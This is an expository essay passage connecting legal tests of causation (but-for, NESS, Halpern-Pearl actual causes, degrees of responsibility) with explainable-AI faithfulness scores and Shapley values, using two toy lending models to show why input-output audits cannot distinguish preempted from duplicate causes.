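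The U.S. Supreme Court came close to this reasoning in *Paroline v. United States* (2014). Doyle Paroline possessed two images of a victim of child sexual abuse, and thousands of other people also possessed images of her. Her losses would have been the same without him, so his conduct failed the but-for test. The Court discussed the Restatement's rule for conduct that is insufficient alone but, combined with other people's conduct, is more than sufficient to cause the harm. It would not use such a rule to make each offender pay for the entire loss, and told lower courts to order an amount that reflected the offender's relative role. The Court was mostly concerned with how much one person should pay, which NESS does not address.

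West urges Scottish courts to consider replacing the but-for test and its exceptions with NESS. One exception comes from *Wardlaw v Bonnington Castings* (1956), in which a worker developed a lung disease from silica dust. The employer was at fault for only a portion of the dust, but the House of Lords held it liable because that portion had made a "material contribution" to the disease. West finds this phrase so vague that judges can apply it by intuition. Under NESS, a court would ask whether some set of exposures was large enough to cause the disease, but only with that portion included. This question is clearer, but a court could answer it only if doctors knew roughly how much dust was enough.

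### Abductive explanations

Computer scientists arrived at a similar idea in a different way. Formal explainable AI is a branch of research that seeks explanations with mathematical guarantees, and its basic tool is the abductive explanation. This is a set of feature values that guarantees the model's output will stay the same however the other features change. The set is also minimal, meaning that dropping any feature from it would break the guarantee.

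A feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it passes the NESS test at the level of inputs. This follows from the two definitions rather than from anything Wright or his critics wrote. For a particular input, a set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the output. Adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, because fixing more values cannot undo the guarantee. A feature passes NESS if it belongs to some sufficient set A that is no longer sufficient without it.

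A feature that belongs to an abductive explanation passes NESS. The explanation is a sufficient set, and because it is minimal, it is not sufficient without the feature.

Now suppose that a feature passes NESS, so that A is sufficient with it and insufficient without it. If we remove features from A one at a time, keeping the remaining set sufficient, until no more can be removed, the resulting set B is an abductive explanation. If B did not contain the feature, B would be part of A without the feature. Adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so A would be sufficient without the feature, which contradicts the assumption. B therefore contains the feature.

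The but-for test also has a counterpart, because a feature belongs to every abductive explanation exactly when changing that feature alone could change the output. If it could not, the other features together are sufficient, and removing the unnecessary ones leaves an abductive explanation without that feature. If it could, no set without the feature can guarantee the output. At the level of inputs, then, but-for causes appear in every abductive explanation and NESS causes in at least one.

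For the applicant with both a fraud flag (F) and a low credit score (S), the abductive explanations are the flag alone and the low score alone. Each guarantees a denial (D), so each passes NESS, but neither is a but-for cause. The result must be the same for PARALLEL, which always runs the credit check, and CASCADE, which skips it for anyone with a flag. Abductive explanations depend only on which inputs lead to which outputs, and the two models give the same output for every input.

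### Applying the completed-process requirement

Distinguishing the models requires applying NESS to each step of the computation, as Beckers's definition does. Variable A is a direct NESS cause of variable B if A's value belongs to a set of actual values that guarantees B's value through B's equation, and the set without A's value does not guarantee it. A is a NESS cause of the outcome if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from A to the outcome.

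In PARALLEL, the low score is a direct cause of the failed credit check (R = 1), and the failed check is a direct cause of the denial. The low score is therefore a cause of the denial, and so is the flag. In CASCADE, the equation for the denial is still D = F or R, but the flag kept the check from running, so R = 0. The low score could have caused the denial only through a failed check, so the flag, which caused the denial directly, is the only cause.

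| Test | PARALLEL | CASCADE |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | Neither | Neither |
| NESS on inputs alone | Flag and low score | Flag and low score |
| NESS with a completed process | Flag and low score | Flag only |

Halpern reaches the same answers by requiring a set to be strongly sufficient, meaning that it still guarantees the outcome when one adds any other facts from the actual case. In CASCADE, the low score by itself guarantees a denial. But if one holds R at its actual value of 0, an applicant with a low score and no flag would get credit, so the guarantee fails. One problem with Halpern's definition is that it requires the guarantee to hold under all background conditions. If bad weather could have called off an election, then on this definition nobody's vote caused the winner's victory. Halpern noticed this and suggested considering only some backgrounds. Beckers found another problem,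 in a case where a supervisor shoots a victim because a trainee has lost his nerve. One of the two was always going to shoot, so the victim's death was guaranteed without any further condition, and on Halpern's definition the supervisor's shot is not a cause.

Beckers's own step-by-step version can count too many facts as causes. For example, a different applicant to CASCADE has a low score and no fraud flag. The credit check ran partly because there was no flag, and the applicant failed it. A complete chain therefore leads from the absence of a flag to the denial, so the absence counts as a cause. But it would be odd to tell people that they were denied credit for not being suspected of fraud. Beckers therefore adds a condition, and the result is the counterfactual NESS definition. Roughly, a fact is a cause only if some alternative to it would not have led to the same outcome along the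 same route or part of it. A flag would have led to denial along part of the same route, skipping the credit check, so the absence of a flag no longer counts. The flag in the original case still counts, because without it the denial would have come by a new route, through the check.

Pisano and colleagues built their models for legal arguments, where most causal rules have exceptions. In the 2025 version, a fact is a cause if assuming its opposite would defeat some explanation of the outcome. In one of their cases, a driver did not brake before a collision, but the car's brakes would not have worked anyway. Under the model, the driver's failure to brake is a cause and the defect is not, because the researchers added an exception that a defect cannot make the brakes fail if nobody presses the pedal. A lawyer for the driver could dispute that exception, but there is nothing to dispute in CASCADE,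 because the lender's code contains the instruction to skip the check.

The 2026 version separates causation from legal relevance and treats Wright's limits on liability as defenses. One limit applies when the victim would have suffered the same harm anyway. A lender using CASCADE could likewise point out that the applicant's low score would have led to a denial even without the flag. That might affect what the lender owes the applicant, but it would not make the low score a reason for the decision.

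These step-by-step versions all exclude the low score only because R appears in the description of the model. If an auditor described CASCADE by its inputs and output alone, as D = F or S, each version would count the low score as a cause again. The lender's code names the credit check as a separate step. A neural network has no such labels, so an auditor would first have to find the activations that show whether the check ran.

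## How do causal models tell a preempted cause from a duplicate one?

In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used structural causal models to define an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event. They updated the definition in 2005, and *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) changed it again. This definition starts from the but-for test and corrects it, whereas NESS starts from sufficient sets of conditions. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass 2025) describes the modified version as but-for causation conditional on some other fact true in the actual case.

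### Why some facts stay fixed

Under the modified definition, a set of facts X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions, which Halpern labels AC1 to AC3.

- AC1: The facts in X and the outcome all occurred.
- AC2: There is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, such that the outcome would not have occurred if the variables in X had taken some other values while those in W kept their actual values.
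- AC3: No smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

AC1 rules out events that never happened. AC3 removes irrelevant details, since otherwise dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire. AC2 is the main condition. When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause.

The standard example shows why W is needed. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. The same argument does not work for Billy, because we would have to hold fixed that Suzy's rock missed, and it hit. Removing a cause often activates a backup, and holding the backup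 fixed in its actual state shows what the original process contributed.

Freezing a variable can also separate two routes by which the same cause affects an outcome. Halpern and Pass imagine that gender affects a loan decision through salary and through a prejudice about who repays loans. If we hold the applicant's perceived reliability at its actual value and change the applicant's gender, any change in the decision must come through salary.

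The original definition was more permissive because it allowed W to take values it never had. One could show that Suzy's throw was a cause by imagining that Billy had not thrown. To keep the same move from making Billy's throw a cause, the definition also required the outcome to occur with the candidate cause present and W at its imagined values, even if any of the remaining variables were returned to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition because the bottle would be intact if Suzy had not thrown and Billy's rock had still not hit it.

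This further condition was not strict enough. Suppose A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead. A's loading of the gun could still count as a cause of the death, because the condition allowed one to imagine that B shot and C did not. The 2005 update fixed this with a stricter condition. The modified definition does not need one, because it only allows W to be held at its actual values.

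But the modified definition treats duplicative causation less naturally. If lightning and an arsonist's match were each enough to start a forest fire, each is a cause under the original definition, but under the modified definition only the two together are a cause, and each is "part of a cause". Halpern suggests that these parts are often what people ordinarily call causes. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) finds that if the parts are counted as causes, the 2005 and modified definitions disagree on only three of his examples. The choice between them therefore seldom affects which reasons belong in an explanation.

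### The lending models again

In both lending models, a fraud flag (F) or a failed credit check (R) leads to denial (D = F or R). In PARALLEL, the check fails whenever the applicant's score is low (R = S), while in CASCADE it fails only when the score is low and there is no fraud flag (R = S and not F). The applicant again has both a flag and a low score.

In CASCADE, R is 0 because the check never ran. If we hold R at 0 and set F to 0, both inputs to D are 0, so the denial disappears and the flag is an actual cause. If we set only S to 0, F is still 1 and the denial remains. Holding F or R fixed makes no difference, since neither would have changed with S. The low score cannot be part of a larger cause either, because only a change to F can remove the denial, and F is already a cause by itself.

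In PARALLEL, R is 1. If we set F to 0, the low score still produces a failed check and a denial, and freezing S or R at 1 doesn't change this. If we set S to 0, the flag still produces a denial. Neither the flag nor the low score is a cause alone, but setting both to 0 removes the denial, so together they are a cause and each is part of it.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) contains an example with the same equations as CASCADE. A bank checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and rejected her anyway. But if we hold fixed that she did not fail a credit check and change only her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender caused the rejection and her credit did not.

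One objection is that the bank's own rules make this frozen situation impossible, since a man with bad credit would have failed the check. Halpern faces a similar difficulty with a railway switch. An engineer flips the switch, which sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, but the tracks rejoin and the train arrives either way. If we hold fixed that the train did not use the left track and undo the flip, the train never arrives, so flipping the switch counts as a cause of its arrival, which sounds wrong. Halpern responds by disregarding abnormal situations, such as one where a train does not take the track the switch is set to. But a situation where an unflagged applicant with a low score does not fail the check is abnormal in the same way, so this response would also stop the flag from being a cause by itself in CASCADE.

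For an audit, it seems better to accept both results. The flip did not affect whether the train arrived, but it is part of how the train got there, and a faithful explanation should describe how a model reached its output.

The answer also depends on the choice of variables. Halpern adds a variable to the forest fire example that is 1 only if there was a match and no lightning, and says that the forest burns if there is lightning or this variable is 1. The lightning is then the only cause, and the match is not even part of one. Halpern defends this by saying that someone who describes the fire this way cares only about whether lightning was responsible. Such freedom to choose variables would be dangerous in an audit, because a lender using PARALLEL could describe its model with a variable for "low score and no flag". The description would still predict every decision correctly, but the low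 score would no longer be a cause. An auditor should therefore accept a variable only if the model itself computes it.

### Why inputs and outputs are not enough

An auditor has to look inside the model because both lending models compute the same function of F and S. Each denies applicants with a flag or a low score and approves all others, so D = F or S.

Suppose a test works only by giving a model inputs and observing its outputs. It can use any number of inputs, base each one on earlier outputs, and draw random numbers. If the random numbers are the same for both models, the first input is the same too. Both models give the same output for it, so the next input is also the same, and so on until the test reaches the same verdict for both. But the correct verdicts differ for the applicant with a flag and a low score, because the score is part of a cause in PARALLEL and a preempted cause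 in CASCADE. The test must therefore be wrong about at least one of the models.

A third lender could run the credit check first and look for a fraud flag only if the applicant passes. Its decisions would again be the same, but now the low score would be the cause and the flag the preempted cause. The correct answer can therefore be both facts, only the flag, or only the score, and the decisions don't show which. Collecting more decisions or choosing a better baseline cannot help. Knowing how long each decision took might help, because a credit check takes time, but that is evidence about an internal step. The problem arises only when the outcome is overdetermined. If an applicant has a low score and no flag, the but-for test correctly identifies the score as the cause in all three models.

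This proof applies a familiar point about causal models to audits. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, notes that a model containing only the two throws and the broken bottle cannot distinguish Suzy's rock hitting first from both rocks hitting at once. Engineers use fault trees to show how component failures combine through AND and OR gates to make a system fail. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, similarly found that two trees can agree on which failures make the system fail and still behave differently as causal models.

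For fault trees, however, the modified definition depends only on which combinations of failures bring the system down, because AND and OR gates never let one failure prevent another. Repairing a component can only reduce failures elsewhere, so holding other parts in their failed state never helps prevent the system's failure. Preemption needs something that works like "not", as in CASCADE, where the flag stops the credit check. Negative weights make this kind of suppression possible in neural networks, and self-repair may be an example.

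### Degrees of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern add a degree of responsibility to the yes-or-no definition of actual causation. The degree is 0 if C is not a cause of the outcome. Otherwise it is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on C.

Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. For one voter's switch to change the winner, five others would first have to switch, making the vote 6–5, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six majority voters has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. The five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0.

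Chockler and Halpern used the original definition, under which the lending models give these results.

| | PARALLEL | CASCADE |
|---|---|---|
| Causes, original definition | Flag and low score, separately | Flag |
| Causes, modified definition | Flag and low score, together | Flag |
| Responsibility of the flag | 1/2 | 1 |
| Responsibility of the low score | 1/2 | 0 |

In PARALLEL, the flag and the low score each make a difference only if the other is removed first. In CASCADE, the flag makes a difference without any other change, because R is already 0. Chockler and Halpern obtain the same numbers for Suzy, whose degree is 1/2 if the model contains only the throws and 1 if it also records whose rock hit. They add that one might refuse to consider cases where Billy throws accurately and still misses. Suzy's degree then falls to 1/2, and by the same reasoning so does the flag's in CASCADE.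 The low score's degree stays at 0, so the preempted cause is still excluded.

These numbers are not shares of the credit or blame, because they don't have to add up to 1. The six degrees in the 6–5 election add up to 6, and the eleven in the 11–0 election add up to 11/6. The numbers also don't measure the size of a contribution. In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. A has a degree of 1, because B's 60 kilograms alone would not have killed them. If A could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing, B's pollution would never have mattered, and B has a degree of 0. But if A could have dumped 50, B's 60 would have been decisive in that case, so B has a degree of 1/2. An auditor who reports such a number therefore has to state which alternative values were allowed, just as an auditor who reports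 an ablation has to state its baseline.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility people should expect their action to have, given what they believe beforehand. If one of ten marksmen has a live bullet and none of them knows who, each has a degree of blame of 1/10, although only one is responsible for the death. An auditor who cannot see inside a lending model is similarly uncertain. If PARALLEL and CASCADE seem equally likely, the expected responsibility of the low score is 1/4, the average of 1/2 and 0, and seeing more decisions would never change that estimate.

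### Brakes that nobody pressed

Causal models have not settled lawyers' disagreements about hard cases. Fischer's *Broken Brakes and Dreaming Drivers* discusses a case inspired by a 1928 Alabama decision. A company rented out a car with defective brakes, the driver never tried to brake, and the car hit a pedestrian. Neither the company's failure to repair the brakes nor the driver's failure to press them passes the but-for test, because the brakes could have helped only if they had worked and the driver had pressed them.

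In Fischer's simple model, the brakes operate if the company has repaired them and the driver presses them, and otherwise the car hits the pedestrian. The company and the driver have matching roles, so any definition that depends only on the model's structure gives both failures the same status. Each failure is a cause under the original definition and part of a cause under the modified one. Wright argued in 2011 that only the driver's failure was a cause, because it interrupted the braking process before the defect could matter. By 2022 he had changed his mind and gave priority to the rental company's failure.

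A causal model can support Wright's earlier view if it says that brakes "fail" only when someone presses them and they do not work. The car then hits the pedestrian if the driver does not press the brakes or if the brakes fail. Nobody pressed them, so they did not fail. If we hold that fixed and imagine that the driver had pressed them, the pedestrian is safe, so the driver's failure is a cause and the company's is not.

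This model has the same equations as CASCADE, with the driver in place of the fraud flag and the defect in place of the low score. The simple model has the same equations as PARALLEL. In both models, the company and the driver act the same way, and the pedestrian is hit under the same combinations of their choices. The models differ only over whether brakes can fail when nobody uses them. Fischer questions the claim that they cannot, and this doubt seems right, since the defect would have stopped the brakes from working whatever the driver did. But the definition of an actual cause does not settle how to describe brakes.

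Halpern thinks it is an advantage that people who disagree about a cause have to debate which model better represents the world. Fischer sees a more modest benefit in that models help lawyers identify the facts that would break the tie. If the driver could also have swerved, for example, the driver's inaction would be a cause by itself. If the driver had known about the brakes, the defect might have influenced the decision not to press them, and the model would need another link. An auditor of CASCADE has an easier job, because the code shows whether the check ran. With a neural network, researchers may disagree about which activations represent the check.

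### What computers can work out

Even once the variables are chosen, finding actual causes can take a great deal of computation. Each variable can be part of the proposed cause, frozen at its actual value or free to respond, so a model with n variables has about 3ⁿ combinations to consider. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single fact is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern, 2014) shows that the problem is in general Σ₂ᴾ-complete under the original definition and D₂ᴾ-complete under the 2005 version, both of which are thought to be harder than NP-complete. Under the original definition, it is only NP-complete when every variable has just two values. These results concern the worst case. For fault trees, Caltais and colleagues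 show that the problem is less complex than in general under the 2005 and modified definitions, and they give algorithms that find every cause under the original and modified ones.

One response is to use an approximate search. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) uses beam search, which keeps only the most promising combinations at each step and builds on those. The user chooses how many to keep, which sets the balance between accuracy and speed. The method handles variables with more than two values and models that involve chance, neither of which earlier practical methods could handle. It needs a heuristic, written for each kind of problem, to estimate how close a change has come to removing the outcome. When the structure of the model is known, a second algorithm divides the search into smaller problems, and Reyd and colleagues proved that this division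 loses no causes.

Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, find every minimal cause of a neural network's prediction exactly. In their loan example, equations describe how five features of an applicant affect one another, and a network turns the features into a risk score. The applicant has high expenses and negative cash flow, and scores 0.66, above the 0.5 cutoff for high risk. Without the high expenses, the score would be 0.41, so the high expenses are a but-for cause. Correcting the cash flow alone does not bring the score below the cutoff, because it also changes the applicant's unsecured exposure. Correcting the cash flow while holding unsecured exposure at its actual value does bring the score below the cutoff, so negative cash flow is also a cause.

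To avoid trying every combination, their algorithm takes a large group of them and calculates limits on the scores the network could give. If every possible score is above the cutoff, it discards the group. If every possible score is below, it has found a cause. Otherwise, it splits the group and tries again. With a limit of three minutes per test, it finished every test with up to 28 variables. At 28 variables, there are about 23 trillion combinations, and the median time was 34.5 seconds. It ran out of time on a third of the tests with 30 variables and all of those with 34. With 20 variables, trying every combination took a median of 92 seconds, compared with 5.8 for the new algorithm. The search by Reyd and colleagues was the fastest with up to 10 variables but always ran out of time with 16 or more.

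Strobel and colleagues found more than one minimal cause in 68.7% of the completed tests, so an explanation that gives only one will often be incomplete. They also studied a network that selects households in a US food-assistance program for checks on benefit errors. Ignoring the links between features raised the median number of causes from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the causes found that way were spurious according to the researchers' model of the program's rules.

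This is progress, but it does not solve the auditor's problem with PARALLEL and CASCADE. The causal model describes the applicant or household and includes the network only as a function from features to a score. Two networks that computed the same function would therefore have the same causes for their scores, even if one skipped the credit check internally.

Urbaniak and colleagues sample many sets W and average the results, rather than searching for a single set that reveals a cause. Each candidate therefore gets a score instead of a yes or no. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause. On a synthetic model that included overdetermination and preemption, the scores agreed with the modified definition in all ten checks. With a 60-minute limit on inexpensive hardware, the method still worked on models too large for an exhaustive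 search. The researchers also applied it to a deployed valuation model trained on millions of data points.

Sampling may miss a cause that only a few rare sets reveal, or need as much computation as an exhaustive search to find it. The scores also depend on how the analyst weights the sets. In Alice's case, the method ranks her credit above her gender if it freezes nothing, but freezing the right facts reverses the ranking. This reversal is possible only because the analyst's model includes whether she failed a credit check. Without that variable, sampling could not reveal that the bank never looked at her score.

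## Which causal test does each feature-explanation score apply?

Researchers usually check an explanation made of input features by altering the input and measuring how strongly the model still supports its original output. That support is a number, s(x), such as the probability that a lending model gives to denying application x. Several faithfulness scores work this way, but they differ in which features are altered and which responses raise the score, so they apply different tests of causation. Matching them to legal tests mostly requires working through their formulas, although legal scholarship has already linked Shapley values to NESS.

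### Removing the reasons or keeping only them

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two scores for a rationale R:

- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)
- sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A high comprehensiveness score counts as a sign that the explanation is faithful, because the model's confidence fell when the stated reasons were removed. A low sufficiency score does too, because the stated reasons alone were enough to keep the model confident.

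The comprehensiveness score applies the but-for test to the whole rationale at once. The sufficiency score applies half of the NESS test, since it checks whether a set of features was enough to produce the output but not whether each member was necessary to the set. It is also easier to pass than the standard for an abductive explanation, which must guarantee the output whatever values the other features take. DeYoung and colleagues test only the case where the other features are removed.

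Removing R leaves only the features outside it, so the comprehensiveness of R equals the sufficiency score of those features. A rationale therefore does badly on comprehensiveness whenever the rest of the input was enough by itself to produce the prediction. The railway's fire in *Kingston* fails the but-for test for the same reason.

Neither score penalizes a rationale for including features the model doesn't use. If a model ignores applicants' phone numbers, adding the phone number to a rationale changes neither score, and a rationale that contains the whole input gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0. DeYoung and colleagues limit this problem by controlling length. They take as many of the highest-ranked words as human annotators marked on average, or they average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. But a short rationale can still contain a feature the model ignores,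 which NESS would exclude.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, built similar scores for image classifiers. A deletion curve plots the probability of the original class as pixels are removed from the most to the least important, and a small area under the curve counts as good. An insertion curve plots the same probability as pixels are restored to a blurred image in the same order, and a large area counts as good. Petsiuk and colleagues call these "causal metrics" and reason that removing the cause "will force the base model to change its decision". This is but-for reasoning, which fails when a second sufficient cause is present. The deletion curve applies the but-for test to larger and larger groups of pixels, while the insertion curve tests whether those groups are enough.

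The two curves also use different baselines. Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They insert pixels into a blurred image, because a classifier might mistake an oval patch on a blank canvas for a balloon.

### Infidelity and Shapley values

Infidelity is a score for feature attributions, which give each feature a number φ. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined it as

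- infidelity = the average of [I·φ − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

Here I is a change to the input, drawn at random from a distribution the user chooses, and I·φ is the fall in the model's score that the attribution predicts for that change. If every feature is 0 or 1 and the baseline is 0, I·φ is the sum of the attributions of the removed features. Infidelity measures how far the predicted fall is from the actual fall, so lower is better.

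The causal test that infidelity applies depends on the choice of I, the changes made to the input. Yeh and colleagues proved that if the changes remove one feature at a time, the attribution with the lowest infidelity scores each feature by the effect of removing it alone, which is the but-for test. If the changes remove groups of features with certain probabilities, the best attribution consists of Shapley values.

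Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. For a model, one starts from the baseline and restores the features one at a time in a random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it arrives. If v(T) is the score with only the features in set T kept, and there are n features, the value of feature i is

- φᵢ = the sum, over every set T without i, of |T|!(n − |T| − 1)!/n! × [v(T with i) − v(T)]

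With only a fraud flag (F) and a low credit score (S), this becomes

- φ(F) = ½ × [v(F) − v(nothing)] + ½ × [v(F and S) − v(S)]

The first bracket shows whether the flag would have been enough alone, and the second shows whether the output would have changed without it. The Shapley value is the average of the two brackets. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) describes the general case as the average amount by which a feature increases the sufficiency of a random set.

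### An OR model and an AND model

Two small models illustrate how these scores differ. Each has two features, both with the value 1 and a baseline of 0. The OR model outputs 1 if at least one feature is 1, and the AND model outputs 1 only if both are.

| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness of either feature alone (high is good) | 0 | 1 |
| Sufficiency score of either feature alone (low is good) | 0 | 1 |
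| Comprehensiveness of both together | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficiency score of both together | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the deletion curve (low is good) | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Area under the insertion curve (high is good) | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Attributions with the lowest infidelity, removing one feature at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Degrees of responsibility | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 1 |

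Under OR, a rationale that names one feature gets the worst comprehensiveness score and a perfect sufficiency score. An auditor who used only comprehensiveness would reject each of two genuine duplicative causes, while one who used only sufficiency would approve an explanation that omitted one of them. Under AND, the same rationale gets the best comprehensiveness score and the worst sufficiency score. A rationale that names both features gets perfect scores on both measures in either model, so its scores do not show whether one feature would have been enough.

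The deletion area under OR is high, at 3/4, but no ranking could lower it because the features have identical roles. A large area can therefore result from a redundant input rather than a bad explanation.

The Shapley values are the same for both models, even though each feature is sufficient but not necessary under OR, and necessary but not sufficient under AND. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility distinguishes the models because its scores don't have to add up to 1.

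All these scores also depend on the baseline. Suppose a lender denies anyone without a guarantor, and neither the applicant nor the baseline application has one. Removing the fact "no guarantor" changes nothing, so its comprehensiveness and Shapley value are both 0, even though a guarantor would have prevented the denial. Its sufficiency score is a perfect 0, but an empty rationale gets the same score because the lender would deny the baseline application too. Tort law avoids this problem by using careful conduct as its baseline.

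The link between Shapley values and NESS comes from Ferey and Dehez's *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (2016). They consider two merged fires, and three people who damage a parked car by leaning on it when no one person is necessary or sufficient for the damage. They argue that someone can contribute to harm without being necessary for it, and that Shapley values measure this contribution consistently with NESS.

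For some models, a feature has a positive Shapley value exactly when it passes the NESS test on inputs. Suppose a model outputs only 0 or 1, and restoring a feature never turns a 1 into a 0. Every term in the Shapley average is then 0 or 1, so the average is positive exactly when some set of features is insufficient for an output of 1 without the feature and sufficient with it.

In other models, the terms can cancel out. A lender might approve a loan only if its currency matches that of the applicant's salary. Suppose an applicant has both in euros, and the baseline is an application with both in dollars, which the lender would also approve. Changing either of the applicant's currencies alone would lead to a denial, so each is a but-for cause of the approval. Starting from the baseline, switching the salary to euros before the loan loses the approval (−1), and switching it after the loan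 restores the approval (+1). These average to 0, and the same is true for the loan's currency, so both currencies have a Shapley value of 0.

Rankings also diverge on real data. In *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict whether a drilling site contains oil or gas. They measured a feature's necessity by how often changing it alone changed the prediction, and its sufficiency by how often giving its value to sites with the opposite prediction switched them. They expected features to be both necessary and sufficient in proportion to their importance, but features that LIME or SHAP ranked higher did not always score higher on either measure. This expectation was too strong because, as the OR and AND models show, an important feature can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient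 without being necessary.

### The wrong reason gets the same marks

The CASCADE lending model skips the credit check when there is a fraud flag, so a flagged applicant's low credit score is a preempted cause. Suppose the lender still gives "low credit score" as its reason. If an auditor removes the low score, the flag still leads to a denial, so comprehensiveness is 0. If the auditor keeps only the low score, the model runs the credit check, the applicant fails it and the model denies the loan, so the sufficiency score is a perfect 0.

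The true reason, "fraud flag", gets the same scores. Without the flag, the applicant fails the credit check and is still denied, and with only the flag, the model denies the loan at once. Both facts have a Shapley value of 1/2, and the deletion and insertion areas are 3/4 whichever fact comes first. The false reason gets a perfect sufficiency score because removing the flag triggers a credit check that never ran in the applicant's actual case.

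Some researchers regard this as a virtue. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) proposes an axiom, implementation invariance, that requires two networks with the same output for every input to get the same attributions. It argues that attributions should not depend on "unimportant aspects of the models". This makes sense if an attribution summarizes how outputs depend on inputs. But PARALLEL, which always runs the credit check, gives the same outputs as CASCADE, even though this denial has different causes in the two models. Any method that obeys the axiom must therefore misdescribe the causes in at least one of them.

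### Three scores, three winners

The faithfulness functional of Shanklin and colleagues is a common form for writing down scores like these. It has three components:

- the comparisons, which are the altered inputs on which to run the model
- the assessment rule, which turns the model's response to each altered input into a mark
- the aggregation rule, which combines the marks into one number

Comprehensiveness uses one comparison, the input without the rationale. The mark is the fall in the model's score, and with only one mark there is nothing to combine. Infidelity uses many random comparisons. Each mark is the squared error of the attribution's prediction, negated so that higher is better, and the result is the average of the marks. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing criteria in this form and sorted them into three groups.

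| Group | Criteria | What counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation | The attributions predict or track changes in the model's score |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness, area over the perturbation curve, prediction gap on important features | Disturbing the chosen features changes the score |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency, insertion curve, prediction gap on unimportant features | The chosen features keep the score high, or disturbing the others leaves it unchanged |

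The dependence criteria are versions of the but-for test, and the criteria in the last group test for sufficiency. The prediction gap on unimportant features comes closest to an abductive explanation, because it varies those features at random instead of setting them all to one baseline. But it averages over random noise, so it guarantees nothing about values the noise rarely produces. The correspondence criteria have no fixed legal counterpart, because the test they apply depends on which features are removed together.

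Shanklin and colleagues proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. In their example, a model with four features gives the input a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions and take the two highest-ranked features of each as its rationale.

| Attributions | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
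|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | Features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution does best on each score. The first matches the individual effects exactly, so its infidelity is 0, but its two features add little to the model's score without the others. The model is ordinary in that restoring a feature never lowers its score. The values 14 and 19 repeat because features 1 and 2 are the only ones besides features 3 and 4, so the comprehensiveness of one pair is the sufficiency score of the other.

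Such reversals also appear in the original results of DeYoung and colleagues. They compared rationales based on gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the output, with rationales based on the model's attention weights. On five of their seven datasets, the gradient rationales had better comprehensiveness but worse sufficiency. Some of the gaps were small, but an auditor choosing the more faithful method on those datasets would have reached opposite answers depending on which score they used.

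### Is one score right?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness scores disagree because each one correctly computes a different quantity, not because some are faulty measures of the same quantity. They argue that all eight criteria share one idea of accuracy, since each judges an explanation by how the model responds to altered inputs. In their view, faithfulness requires an explanation's claim about the model to be accurate, but leaves open what the claim is, which alternatives it covers and how strictly it must hold. The answers should depend on what the explanation is for, as they do in the paper's analysis of US credit notices.

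The best argument for a single correct score is a theorem in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). Lundberg and Lee set out three properties that attributions should have. Local accuracy means the attributions and the baseline output add up to the model's output. Missingness means absent features get 0. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its attribution does not fall. They showed that only Shapley values have all three properties. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves a similar result with a restricted form of consistency and a symmetry condition.

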